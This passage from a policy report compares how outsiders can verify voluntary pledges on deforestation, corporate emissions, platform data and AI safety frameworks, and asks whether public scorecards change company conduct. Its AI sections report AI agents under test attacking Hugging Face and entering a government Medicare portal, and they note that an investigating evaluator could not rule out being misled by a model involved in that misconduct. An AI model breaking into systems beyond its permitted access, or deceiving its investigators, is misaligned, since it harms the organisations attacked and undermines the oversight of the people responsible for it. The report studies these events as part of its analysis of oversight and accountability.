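Stelling and colleagues accept that the scores may be low because AI companies have had only a few years to develop their methods, while aviation and nuclear power had decades. The benchmark is also SaferAI's own, since it comes from an earlier proposal led by one of the same researchers. But reaching the 54% in the last row requires no new methods. A typical company could triple its score by adopting practices that its competitors have already put in writing.

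The scores measure what companies wrote rather than what they did, so they can underrate a careful company with a vague framework or overrate a careless one that ignores its detailed framework. Cohere's score also partly reflects its choice of subject. METR notes that Cohere's framework concentrates more on risks in particular uses of AI than on catastrophes.

Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without explaining how to measure them. Under the Seoul text, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but outsiders cannot do that when the threshold depends on an undefined word. Most companies also qualified major steps, such as pausing development, with "may consider" or "as appropriate", and did not make clear who would make the final decision.

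### The White House promises of 2023

Wang and colleagues' scoring of the White House promises is the closest systematic study of what companies did, not just what they wrote in their frameworks. These were not summit commitments, but the Seoul signatories reaffirmed several of the same practices, including outside testing of models and protection of model weights.

The researchers used only documents that the 16 companies had published by 31 December 2024. Two team members independently scored each company on all 30 indicators. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, although Apple had signed only in July 2024.

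The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74% on Wang and colleagues' measure of disclosure, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. In Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, members did worse than outsiders, but King and Lenox measured pollution rather than disclosure, so the two results are only loosely comparable. The Forum's members are also some of the largest developers, with more staff to write disclosures.

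Scores varied widely between promises. Companies averaged 92% for marking AI-generated images and sound, but many got full marks only because they made no such models. Among the eight that did, the average was 84%. Companies averaged 34% for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Protection of model weights came last, with an average of 17%. (One passage in the paper says 22.9%, but the scores it reports for individual companies are consistent with 17%.)

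A low score does not prove a breach, because only one of the eight promises required public reporting. A company may stay silent for security reasons, or because some information belongs partly to a government or another company that may not agree to its release.

Companies have a weaker case for secrecy when they publish nothing at all. At least one company had published adequate evidence on each of the three indicators for protecting model weights, so the others could probably have published more without helping thieves. A high score doesn't prove good conduct either, because the researchers gave companies credit for any constructive step, even if their other conduct conflicted with it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

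### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which predates the Seoul text, also contained a promise to stop. It set increasingly strict levels of safety measures for more capable models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate measures in place before its models reached the next level.

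The policy affected Anthropic's conduct at least once. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger protections against theft and misuse because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached one of the policy's thresholds. This shows that Anthropic would pay for safeguards, but not that it would give up a launch, since the protections were ready and it did not have to pause.

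Anthropic published version 3.0, which dropped the old promise, on 24 February 2026. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarises a TIME report, the company now promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic (2026) said the new version also included measures to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

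Anthropic mainly argued that the risk of catastrophe depends on every leading developer, so one company cannot remove it by stopping. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company as saying that if it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that Anthropic also said governments had come to put competitiveness and economic growth first.

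Zhang and colleagues quote METR's policy director, who called the change "more evidence that society is not prepared" for potentially catastrophic risks from AI. He also worried about a "frog-boiling effect". Under the old policy, crossing a threshold triggered a definite response. Without such thresholds, a company can accept slightly more risk with each new model and never reach an obvious stopping point.

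People also disagreed about how firm the original promise had been. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the new version in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post in which he spoke only for himself. He wrote that Anthropic had always warned in the policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but that people could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself. A reader commenting on another copy of the post quoted an earlier description of such commitments, "if needed, we will delay AI deployment and/or development", and argued that it would be strange to assume an unstated exception for when competitors did not delay.

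Anthropic's argument is strongest if a pause would not influence anyone else. The company would then lose business and influence while the overall danger stayed about the same. The critics' case is stronger if a pause by a leading developer would put pressure on the others or persuade governments to act. In February 2026 nobody had good evidence about this, because no leading developer had tried it. (OpenAI did pause some training later that year, after its AI agents had attacked another company.)

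Every other developer can make the same argument. If each company will pause only when its competitors do, none will pause first, however dangerous the models become. TikTok attached a similar condition to its fact-checking promises under the EU disinformation code. Competition was not new in 2026, and a promise to pause is most needed when competitors are moving quickly. According to Anthropic, what had changed was that the industry had not reached the agreement on risks the company had hoped for.

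By the definitions used earlier, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause and weakened its policy as a whole. Whether it also broke its Seoul commitment is arguable. The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they publicly give reasons, which Anthropic did. But a company that will continue because its competitors are continuing has kept little of its promise "not to develop or deploy" a model whose risks it cannot control.

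Anthropic has continued to revise the policy. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions since 2023, five of them from 2026.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Some other developers had already made their promises depend on what competitors did, including in frameworks they published around the time of the Paris summit. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly. OpenAI also narrowed the framework's scope by removing persuasion from the severe risks it tracks.

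Google DeepMind instead widened the scope of its framework. Version 3.0, published in September 2025, covers harmful manipulation and models that act against their developers' intentions, as well as weapons, hacking and automated AI research.

A framework can also become weaker without any change to its text if it compares a model with what is already available. METR quotes Meta's framework as basing its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If a competitor released a model that can help an amateur make a dangerous virus, a new Meta model with the same ability might no longer uniquely enable the attack, so the framework would not require Meta to stop.

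OpenAI's threshold for help with biological and chemical weapons avoids this problem because it compares the model with the tools available in 2021, a baseline that competitors' new releases do not change. Google DeepMind similarly compares its models with a world without generative AI. Meta can reasonably argue that holding back a model may prevent little harm if attackers can use another one. But as more companies release dangerous models, fewer of Meta's own would reach its threshold.

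Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments in the 12 frameworks had weakened over time without a clear justification. They argue that outsiders cannot easily tell sensible updates from retreats without a log of changes and the reasons for them. The Seoul signatories had promised to publish such reasons, so a company that weakens its framework without explanation breaks the pledge even if the new text is defensible.

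Some recent changes have weakened the frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute found in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that all four of these developers and xAI had published fuller ones as legal deadlines approached. It judged that the frameworks still had "weak teeth".

### The pledges of 2026

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, companies promised to share data on how people use AI and to evaluate their models in more languages. These two promises had little to do with severe risks, and keeping them is unlikely to cost a developer much. Developers already collect usage data, and a model that works well in Hindi or Swahili is easier to sell in India or East Africa. In the incentive condition, the saving S from breaking these promises is small, so companies may well keep them even if there is no penalty for breaking them.

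A company that already published usage statistics and tested its models in many languages could keep both promises without doing anything new. To measure the summit's effect, researchers would have to compare what companies published before and after it. There is no public tally of which companies have kept the promises comparable to METR's list of frameworks.

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. All six had signed the Seoul commitments. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan. Companies will adopt controls to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of their models, meaning what the models can do and whether they behave as intended. They will give oversight staff enough power to prevent models from hacking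 into technical systems. They will let third parties assess them, and an independent committee of the board will review reports on how well the controls work.

The plan addresses some of the gaps that SaferAI found. Seven of the 12 frameworks had scored zero on internal audit, and most described no senior executive in charge of risk. But the requirements for outside assessment are broad, and Duball mentions no risk thresholds and no promise to stop development. In those respects the new pledge is weaker than the Seoul text.

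The White House announced no means of enforcement. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", while continuing to oppose federal legislation. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the agreement "a start". An early test of compliance will be whether each company names an outside assessor and sets up the board committee.

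## How far outsiders can check each kind of pledge

At least two of the six developers that signed the White House commitments, Anthropic and OpenAI, have named outside assessors, but these assessors can see only what the companies agree to show them. Forest pledges are easier to check, because anyone with satellite images can see that a farmer has cleared land. Emissions and platform pledges fall in between, because companies publish figures regularly but keep the underlying records private.

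| | Forests | Emissions | Platforms | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can observe | Cleared land | Totals that the company calculates | Public posts and the company's own counts | Published policies and test results |
| Who checks | Traders, governments, campaigners | Firms that the company hires | Auditors, regulators, researchers | Evaluators that the company invites |
| Main source of error | Missing links between farm and buyer | Average emission factors, gaps in scope 3 | Incomplete data, content nobody detected | Selected or redacted evidence, weak tests |
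| Typical delay | Days or weeks for alerts, up to a year for official maps | Months after the year ends | Up to several months | Same day for documents, weeks or months for internal conduct |
| Cost | Low for images, high for tracing | Low to read a report, high to audit it | High for anyone handling large data sets | Low for documents, high for investigations |
| Must the company consent? | Not for images, usually for sales records | Usually, for the underlying records | Yes, unless a law requires access | Yes, for most internal evidence |

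### From a cleared field to a shipment

To show that a product came from newly cleared land, an investigator needs four kinds of evidence:

1. Satellite images show where and when the forest disappeared. Clouds can hide land for weeks, and small clearings are easy to miss.
2. A land registry or concession map names the holder. An outdated entry or a hidden owner can break the chain here.
3. Sales records show who bought the crop.
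4. Records from mills, silos and refineries show where it went after someone mixed it with other crops.

Outsiders can get satellite images without a company's permission, and many land registries are public. They usually can't trace what a farm sells to its buyer, because the sales records belong to the farmer and the buyer. The soy traders avoided this problem by refusing all soy from any farm listed for deforestation, so they only had to know which farm they were buying from.

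Satellite images can provide good evidence against a landowner who clears forest but very little against a consumer brand, because palm oil from many plantations is mixed before it reaches the brand. Suppose a mill buys fruit from 20 plantations, one of which has just cleared forest and supplies 5% of the fruit. The mill presses all the fruit together and sells the oil to a refinery that buys from 30 mills. A chocolate maker further along the supply chain cannot tell by testing its chocolate whether any of the oil came from that plantation. It needs the mill's delivery records, and an analyst without them has to guess which plantations supply the mill based on how far away they are.

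### One electricity bill, two emissions totals

Most corporate emissions figures are estimates. A company multiplies the amount of an activity, such as the litres of diesel it burns, by an emission factor, which is the average amount of greenhouse gas released per unit of that activity. The result therefore depends on which factor the company uses. Many US power stations are an exception because they measure the carbon dioxide in their chimneys.

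Take an invented company whose local grid emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour (MWh). It buys renewable electricity certificates for part of its use in the first year and for all of it in the second:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used | 50,000 MWh | 60,000 MWh |
| Covered by certificates | 40,000 MWh | 60,000 MWh |
| Location-based emissions | 50,000 × 0.4 = 20,000 tonnes | 60,000 × 0.4 = 24,000 tonnes |
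| Market-based emissions | 10,000 × 0.5 = 5,000 tonnes | 0 |

The market-based method uses a higher factor, 0.5, for electricity without certificates, because other customers have already claimed some of the grid's clean power. If the company had promised to cut these emissions by 20%, it would have met the target under one method and missed it under the other, even with correct arithmetic in both. Outsiders can redo the calculation only if the company publishes its electricity use, certificates and factors.

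Scope 3 figures are less certain because the company often lacks data on the activities that produce the emissions. A supermarket that knows little about its beef suppliers may multiply its spending on beef by an industry-average emissions factor. If it spends $10 million and the factor is 2 kilograms per dollar, it reports 20,000 tonnes. A 10% rise in beef prices then adds 2,000 tonnes even if the supermarket sells no more meat, and the total doesn't fall if a supplier cuts its methane emissions.

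Companies also leave emissions out of their reports. In *Harmonizing corporate carbon footprints*, Klaaßen and Stoll (2021) corrected technology companies' reports for missing activities and inconsistent figures, and estimated that the reports had omitted about half of total emissions. Their corrected total is also an estimate, but omissions that large could hide most of the cuts that companies promise.

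Many companies pay an outside firm to check their figures. The firm often gives "limited assurance", which means it does fewer tests than it would for a financial audit and states only that it found no sign of a material error. It mainly checks the company's records and calculations rather than measuring emissions, so it could properly approve both totals in the example. The company also decides which figures the firm checks and may leave out much of scope 3.

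### What researchers lost on the platforms

A platform holds nearly all the evidence about what its users saw. For years researchers relied on tools that the companies offered voluntarily and could withdraw. Twitter ended free data access for academics in 2023. In a survey that year by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a group that defends such access, researchers reported cancelling, suspending or changing more than 100 studies as a result. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which journalists and researchers had used to follow how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement is open to academic and non-profit researchers but not to most news organisations.

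The EU's Digital Services Act has restored some of this access as a legal right. Researchers who meet its conditions can ask the largest platforms for public data. Since October 2025 they can also apply for non-public data through a national regulator, which checks the applicant and the project. Both routes are limited to research on risks the Act covers, so they do not replace a tool that a reporter could open the day after an election. Enforcing access can also take years. X did not promise eligible researchers free public data until 2026, after a fine.

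Researchers who do get data may not know whether it is complete. In 2021 Facebook admitted that a data set it had given to academics left out about half of its US users. An Italian researcher, Fabio Giglietto, had noticed that it didn't match figures Facebook had published elsewhere, and he had little else to compare it with.

### What a published AI document can show

Outsiders can easily check whether an AI developer has published a safety framework or a system card, which describes a model's tests and risks. They can also compare versions to see what changed. Wang and colleagues used this kind of public evidence for their scores. They recommend that companies report what they did for each promise, perhaps six months after making a pledge.

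A careful reader can sometimes find weaknesses in the reasoning too. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report on the automation of AI research. METR judged that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey.

Outsiders can find other errors only if they see the internal data. METR worked with such data at Anthropic for 11 weeks, until late October 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models at roughly twice its earlier rate, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research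 group says*. Checking only whether Anthropic had published a risk report would have missed this problem.

The public still cannot properly check METR's estimate. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a reasonable ground for secrecy, but it also suits Anthropic's commercial interests.

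Internal use of models is similarly hard to see. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that between July and October, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released when METR published. Outsiders can't test a model without access to it, and they may not know it exists.

Outsiders need inside access to test other safeguards as well as the security of model weights, about which most companies publish very little. METR sent a staff member to test Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision), and later ran a similar exercise at OpenAI with Redwood Research, another non-profit. Each exercise took three weeks and found new vulnerabilities.

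Even with full access, an evaluator could not settle whether a model is safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), said it is "very difficult" to learn much from test results about behaviour outside the test setting. An evaluator may be able to confirm that a company ran the tests it promised but still not know how the model will behave in use.

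### What two incidents revealed about disclosure

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, rather than the planned two, and questioned nine of its researchers. METR took no fee, but the team used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

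OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and agreed with the investigators on seven questions, which did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. The investigators could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR reported no important redactions beyond those it described in the text.

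The extra days gave the investigators a fuller set of records. OpenAI first supplied about 285 records of agents' activity, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI provided a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. To test whether the set was complete, the investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the record of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that they had slightly more than 90% of the relevant activity.

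METR then had too much to read, so it left most of the analysis to an OpenAI model that had taken part in the misconduct. METR said it could not rule out that the model had misled it. Although METR had better evidence than any outsider working from public documents, it still depended on OpenAI for both the data and the model that analyzed most of it.

The Decoder reports that, for a thorough investigation, METR wants to run every model involved, see complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. The August investigation met only some of these conditions.

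Hugging Face at least knew about the attack, and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. In Australia the affected agency did not notice at all. An OpenAI agent got into non-public parts of a government portal for Medicare statistics on 19 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from government documents:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
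| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI has recorded the incident after reviewing old test and training runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office is informed | 92 |

OpenAI said it had been "validating and investigating the facts" between finding the breach and reporting it, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. It also said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The government caused some of the later delay. A senior official planned to ask OpenAI not to publicise the breach without mutual agreement, so a government that learns of an incident may not tell the public.

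The Medicare case became known because OpenAI searched its old records and reported what it found. A company that does not search, or does not report what it finds, may appear to have a cleaner record, so the number of incidents a developer discloses is a poor measure of how safely it operates.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

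Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started to receive access to the company's internal systems. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the team has six members, who can use these systems roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction.

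Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic will also pay another evaluator, Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already runs a joint business group. In an open letter reported in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer.

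METR avoids taking payment from the companies it evaluates, but it still depends on them for access. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the need for good working relationships influenced the process. For example, METR set a fairly high bar for disputing redactions.

The agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November are narrower. METR will examine misbehaviour in a single large training run. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, will send six people for four months. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi welcomes the work but argues that it falls well short of employee-level access, and points out that none of the four projects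 checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it is too early to record the pledge as missed.

Staff may also be wary of talking to evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

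### Does easy checking lead to compliance?

Companies do not reliably keep a pledge just because outsiders can easily check it. AI developers' promise to publish safety frameworks was the easiest of these pledges to check, but eight of the 20 signatories missed the deadline. Outside certification also made no detectable difference under Responsible Care. In both cases, companies caught falling short faced little penalty.

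Better checking can also lead companies to promise less, as the large platforms did before the disinformation audits. Once keeping the soy moratorium threatened to cost them money, the main traders announced their exit, even though they could still identify offending farms.

Verifiability on its own is therefore a poor predictor of compliance, and it helps mainly when a breach also brings a real penalty. Pledges about AI developers' internal conduct have a further weakness, because the developer can influence the chance of detection. Satellites can monitor a soy farm without the farmer's cooperation, but an AI developer can narrow an evaluator's questions, redact the evidence or decline to renew the agreement. It has the most reason to do so when it has broken a pledge.

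## Whether public scorecards change what companies do

Few customers or investors will read an evaluator's full report on a company, which may run to hundreds of pages. A public scorecard condenses this kind of evidence into a grade that anyone can use to compare companies. The best-known study of such grades found that companies with poor environmental ratings later cut their toxic emissions more than other companies did. There is no comparable evidence for the scorecards that grade forest and AI pledges, and much of their grading is based on what companies publish rather than what they do.

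### How a scorecard works

Global Canopy's Forest 500, which has scored companies since 2014, now covers the 500 with the most influence over nine commodities linked to deforestation. Global Canopy's *2023 Forest 500 Company Assessment Methodology* (2023) describes a fairly typical procedure:

1. The staff choose indicators, such as whether a company has set a cut-off date for deforestation.
2. They collect evidence for each indicator, mostly from the company's own website.
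3. They invite replies. In 2023 companies had two weeks to comment on their assessments, and could point only to documents that were already public during the assessment period.
4. They award points for each answer and weight the categories.
5. They publish the scores.

The weights can decide the ranking. Take two invented palm oil buyers. Company A has excellent policies but buys little deforestation-free oil, while Company B has thin policies and better purchases:

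| | Policies (out of 100) | Results (out of 100) | Score if policies count for 60% | Score if policies count for 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 90 | 30 | **66** | 45 |
| Company B | 50 | 60 | 54 | **57.5** |

A ranks first if policies count for more than about 43% of the total, and B ranks first if they count for less. The World Benchmarking Alliance, which ranks companies on many subjects, weights all indicators in an area equally, according to its *Scoring approach for 2026 benchmarks*. Equal weighting still involves a choice, because adding a second indicator on policies gives policies more weight.

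Global Canopy has increased the weight its scores give to action. Implementation and reporting made up 64% of a company's score in 2023. Implementation, reporting and verification made up 75% in the latest edition, *Data shows regulation drives action* (2026). Changes of method can change a company's standing even if the company has done nothing differently. Three companies dropped out of the Forest 500 "leaders" in that edition because Global Canopy had added indicators on how producers monitor their suppliers.

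Even the points for implementation often reward documents. In the 2023 method, a company could earn five points for reporting what share of a commodity was deforestation-free, but only three for how high the verified share was. It could earn another half a point for showing awareness that forests matter, and it could do that by adding the phrase "high conservation value forest" to a web page, because assessors accepted the phrase as proof.

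### Commitments and results on forests

Two other scorecards cover palm oil. WWF sent questionnaires to 285 retailers and manufacturers and scored them out of 24 (Jadhav and Chong, *Palm Oil Buyers Scorecard*, 2024). Up to ten points depend on how much certified oil a company buys and through which supply model. SPOTT, run by the British conservation charity ZSL, scores 100 producers, processors and traders on what they disclose. Its latest results are in ZSL's *Palm oil assessment summary* (2025).

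| Scorecard | Companies with a commitment | Companies reporting results |
|---|---|---|
| Forest 500, 2025 assessment | 332 of 500 for at least one commodity, 146 for all of theirs | 120 of 500 report that over half their volume of at least one commodity is free of deforestation and conversion |
| WWF scorecard, 2024 | 91% of those that replied promise to buy only RSPO-certified palm oil | 59% say they do |
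| SPOTT, October 2025 | 54 of 82 promise zero deforestation | 25 of 82 disclose how much land they have cleared since a set date |

The figure of 120 comes from Mongabay's *EUDR is starting to steer company actions despite slow progress* (2026). The three rows measure different things, but in each, far more companies have made a promise than can show a result.

The WWF percentages probably overstate the industry's performance, because 157 of the 285 companies did not reply. How far purchases fall short of promises varies by sector. Among makers of non-food goods such as cosmetics, 91% had promised to buy only certified oil and 32% had done so by 2023, according to WWF (2024). Among food manufacturers, the figures were 93% and 70%.

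CDP, whose survey supplied the data on emissions targets, also scores companies on forests, using their answers to a questionnaire. In 2024 it gave the most weight to how fully companies report on their commodities and how much of their supply is deforestation-free. This approach differs from its 2019 business-risk ranking of consumer goods companies.

A high score is weak evidence of what a company actually does. The palm oil company SIPEF joined the Forest 500 leaders in the 2025 assessment, the same year as its disputed conversion of peat inside a certified concession. Global Canopy notes that another new leader, PT Citra Borneo Indah, is linked to cases of non-compliance. Global Canopy's *How to interpret Forest 500 scores guide* (2024) warns that a high score doesn't guarantee a company has no exposure to deforestation.

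Companies value good scores. Sinar Daily's *SD Guthrie hits top spot in SPOTT assessment* says the Malaysian producer's 97.5% score highlights its "commitment to responsible palm oil production", although SPOTT measures transparency. ZSL, which runs SPOTT, cautions that policies may not lead to action.

### Whether a poor rating changes conduct

Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How Firms Respond to Being Rated*, studied several hundred US companies. The ratings came from KLD, an agency that advised investors who wanted to avoid irresponsible companies. KLD greatly expanded its coverage in the early 2000s, so many companies received their first rating because of that expansion rather than anything they had just done. They compared the later toxic emissions of companies that got poor ratings with those of companies that got better ratings or none.

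The companies with poor ratings improved more. The difference came mainly from companies in highly regulated industries and those with cheap ways to improve. This is evidence about conduct, because the emissions figures came from the same compulsory factory reports that King and Lenox used for Responsible Care. The comparison is imperfect because KLD did not assign poor ratings at random, and a company with an unusually bad record may have improved anyway.

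Rating a company may also affect its competitors. Sharkey and Bromley (2015), in *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?*, found that a company's toxic emissions depended partly on how many of its peers were rated. In some circumstances, this was true even for companies that weren't rated themselves. If so, comparing rated and unrated companies could understate the total effect of ratings.

These findings may not carry over to forest scorecards. A factory can often cut its emissions by changing a process it controls, while a food company has to trace ingredients through several other businesses. KLD's ratings also went to investors who had already decided to use them. And a rating may not reflect a broken promise, as with the two agencies whose environmental scores mostly did not fall after companies missed their emissions targets.

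Forest 500's record suggests that a public score is often not enough. After 12 years of assessments, 24 companies have never published a deforestation commitment. The share of companies with commitments for all their commodities rose from 27% to 29% in the latest year. SPOTT also recorded a slow rise. ZSL's *Palm oil sector progress stalls ahead of COP30* reports that 29 of 50 companies (58%) had zero-deforestation commitments in 2017 and 54 of 82 (66%) had them in 2025, though the two groups of companies were different.

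More than a quarter of the Forest 500 companies reported some form of action in 2025 that they had not reported the year before. IKEA, for example, newly reported that it monitors its leather supply chain. But an assessment of public documents can't show whether a company has started monitoring or has only started reporting it.

Global Canopy credits the changes mainly to the EU's forthcoming deforestation law. It found that 68 companies cite the law in documents about deforestation, including 45 that cite it in connection with tracing their supplies. This is good evidence that companies were preparing for the law, but weaker evidence of how much the law changed what they did, because companies may mention a law when describing work they had already planned.

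### Grades for AI developers

The most prominent AI scorecard is the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition in July 2026. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, and five replied.

Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best from A to F. The Institute set no fixed weights within an area, so each expert decided which indicators mattered most. It averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six areas to get the overall grade:

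| Company | Overall score (4.3 is the maximum) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

"Existential safety" means a company's preparation for extreme risks, such as losing control of a model more capable than people. No company received an overall grade above C+. (The Institute gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text.)

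The experts also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause, partly by making them depend on what competitors do. The general press covered the finding, for instance in WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), but it had surprisingly little effect on the grades. Anthropic kept first place and the best grade for safety frameworks, although one expert wrote that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. Because the overall grade averages many practices, a company can break an important promise and still move up, which makes the Index a poor way to penalise a particular breach.

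Two smaller projects looked more directly at promises. The Seoul Tracker, a report card published as the Paris summit opened in February 2025, graded the safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul. The grades reflected the quality of the text and, where there was evidence, how companies had acted on it, but they were largely one person's judgement. AI Lab Watch, run by Zach Stein-Perlman, assessed how developers were trying to avert catastrophic risks. It was last updated in September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, which still uses its records of safety research.

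Once a publisher stops updating a scorecard, readers can no longer use it to spot broken pledges. SPOTT is at risk because ZSL paused it after the 2025 palm oil assessment and says its future depends on funding.

### What companies did after the grades

Some AI developers changed their practices between editions of the Index, for instance by publishing fuller safety frameworks. Google DeepMind's now covers the company's internal use of its models. Meta described its risks in more detail. But legal deadlines in the US and Europe were approaching at the same time, and Meta had reorganised its leadership, so the grades may not have caused any of these changes.

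By contrast, for the first time since the Index began, xAI did not return the Institute's survey, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. It may have seen no benefit in answering, or it may have had other priorities.

The grades are also hard to compare over time because the Institute added two indicators in 2026, on safety incidents and military use, and one new expert joined the panel. They also go out of date quickly. The Institute's staff finished collecting evidence too early for the experts to consider the attack on Hugging Face in July or the breach of the Australian Medicare portal by OpenAI's agent, which OpenAI had not yet disclosed.

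### Objections to the graders

Many graders want companies or governments to act in particular ways. Qahwa World's *Coffee Sector Lags on Deforestation Commitments, Forest 500 Finds* notes that Global Canopy has publicly opposed further delays to the EU deforestation law, and Global Canopy concludes in its own report that the law works. One indicator in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index records whether a company endorsed a 2025 call, organised by the Institute, to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A developer could have good safety practices and still disagree with that call.

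The Institute answers that independent experts award the grades and that it publishes the evidence they saw. Readers can therefore check whether a company has a whistleblowing policy, even if they distrust the Institute. But it keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the experts disagreed. One of the seven experts leads Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

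Graders also depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. The Institute concedes that it can't verify companies' claims and often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. It left the protection of model weights out of the Index because companies publish so little about it, although this is one of the subjects on which outsiders most need information.

Candid companies may also score worse for their honesty. A developer that reports an incident gives the experts something to criticise, while a silent one may seem to have a clean record. On whistleblowing, some experts found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation there. Overall, though, silence hurt companies' grades more than candour did. Anthropic earned its best grade, a B+, for sharing information, and the two companies with the lowest scores had disclosed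 very little. Forest 500 similarly gave producers two points in 2023 for disclosing how many of their sites had broken their deforestation policy.

Companies sometimes dispute how a grader interprets their pledges. Global Canopy listed the Brazilian meatpacker Minerva among 14 companies that had backtracked, because Minerva had changed the wording of its commitments to cover only illegal deforestation. Minerva told Mongabay that it had promised in 2021 to end illegal deforestation and still stood by that promise. The two disagree about which of Minerva's statements counts as the pledge.

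### Who has to use the score

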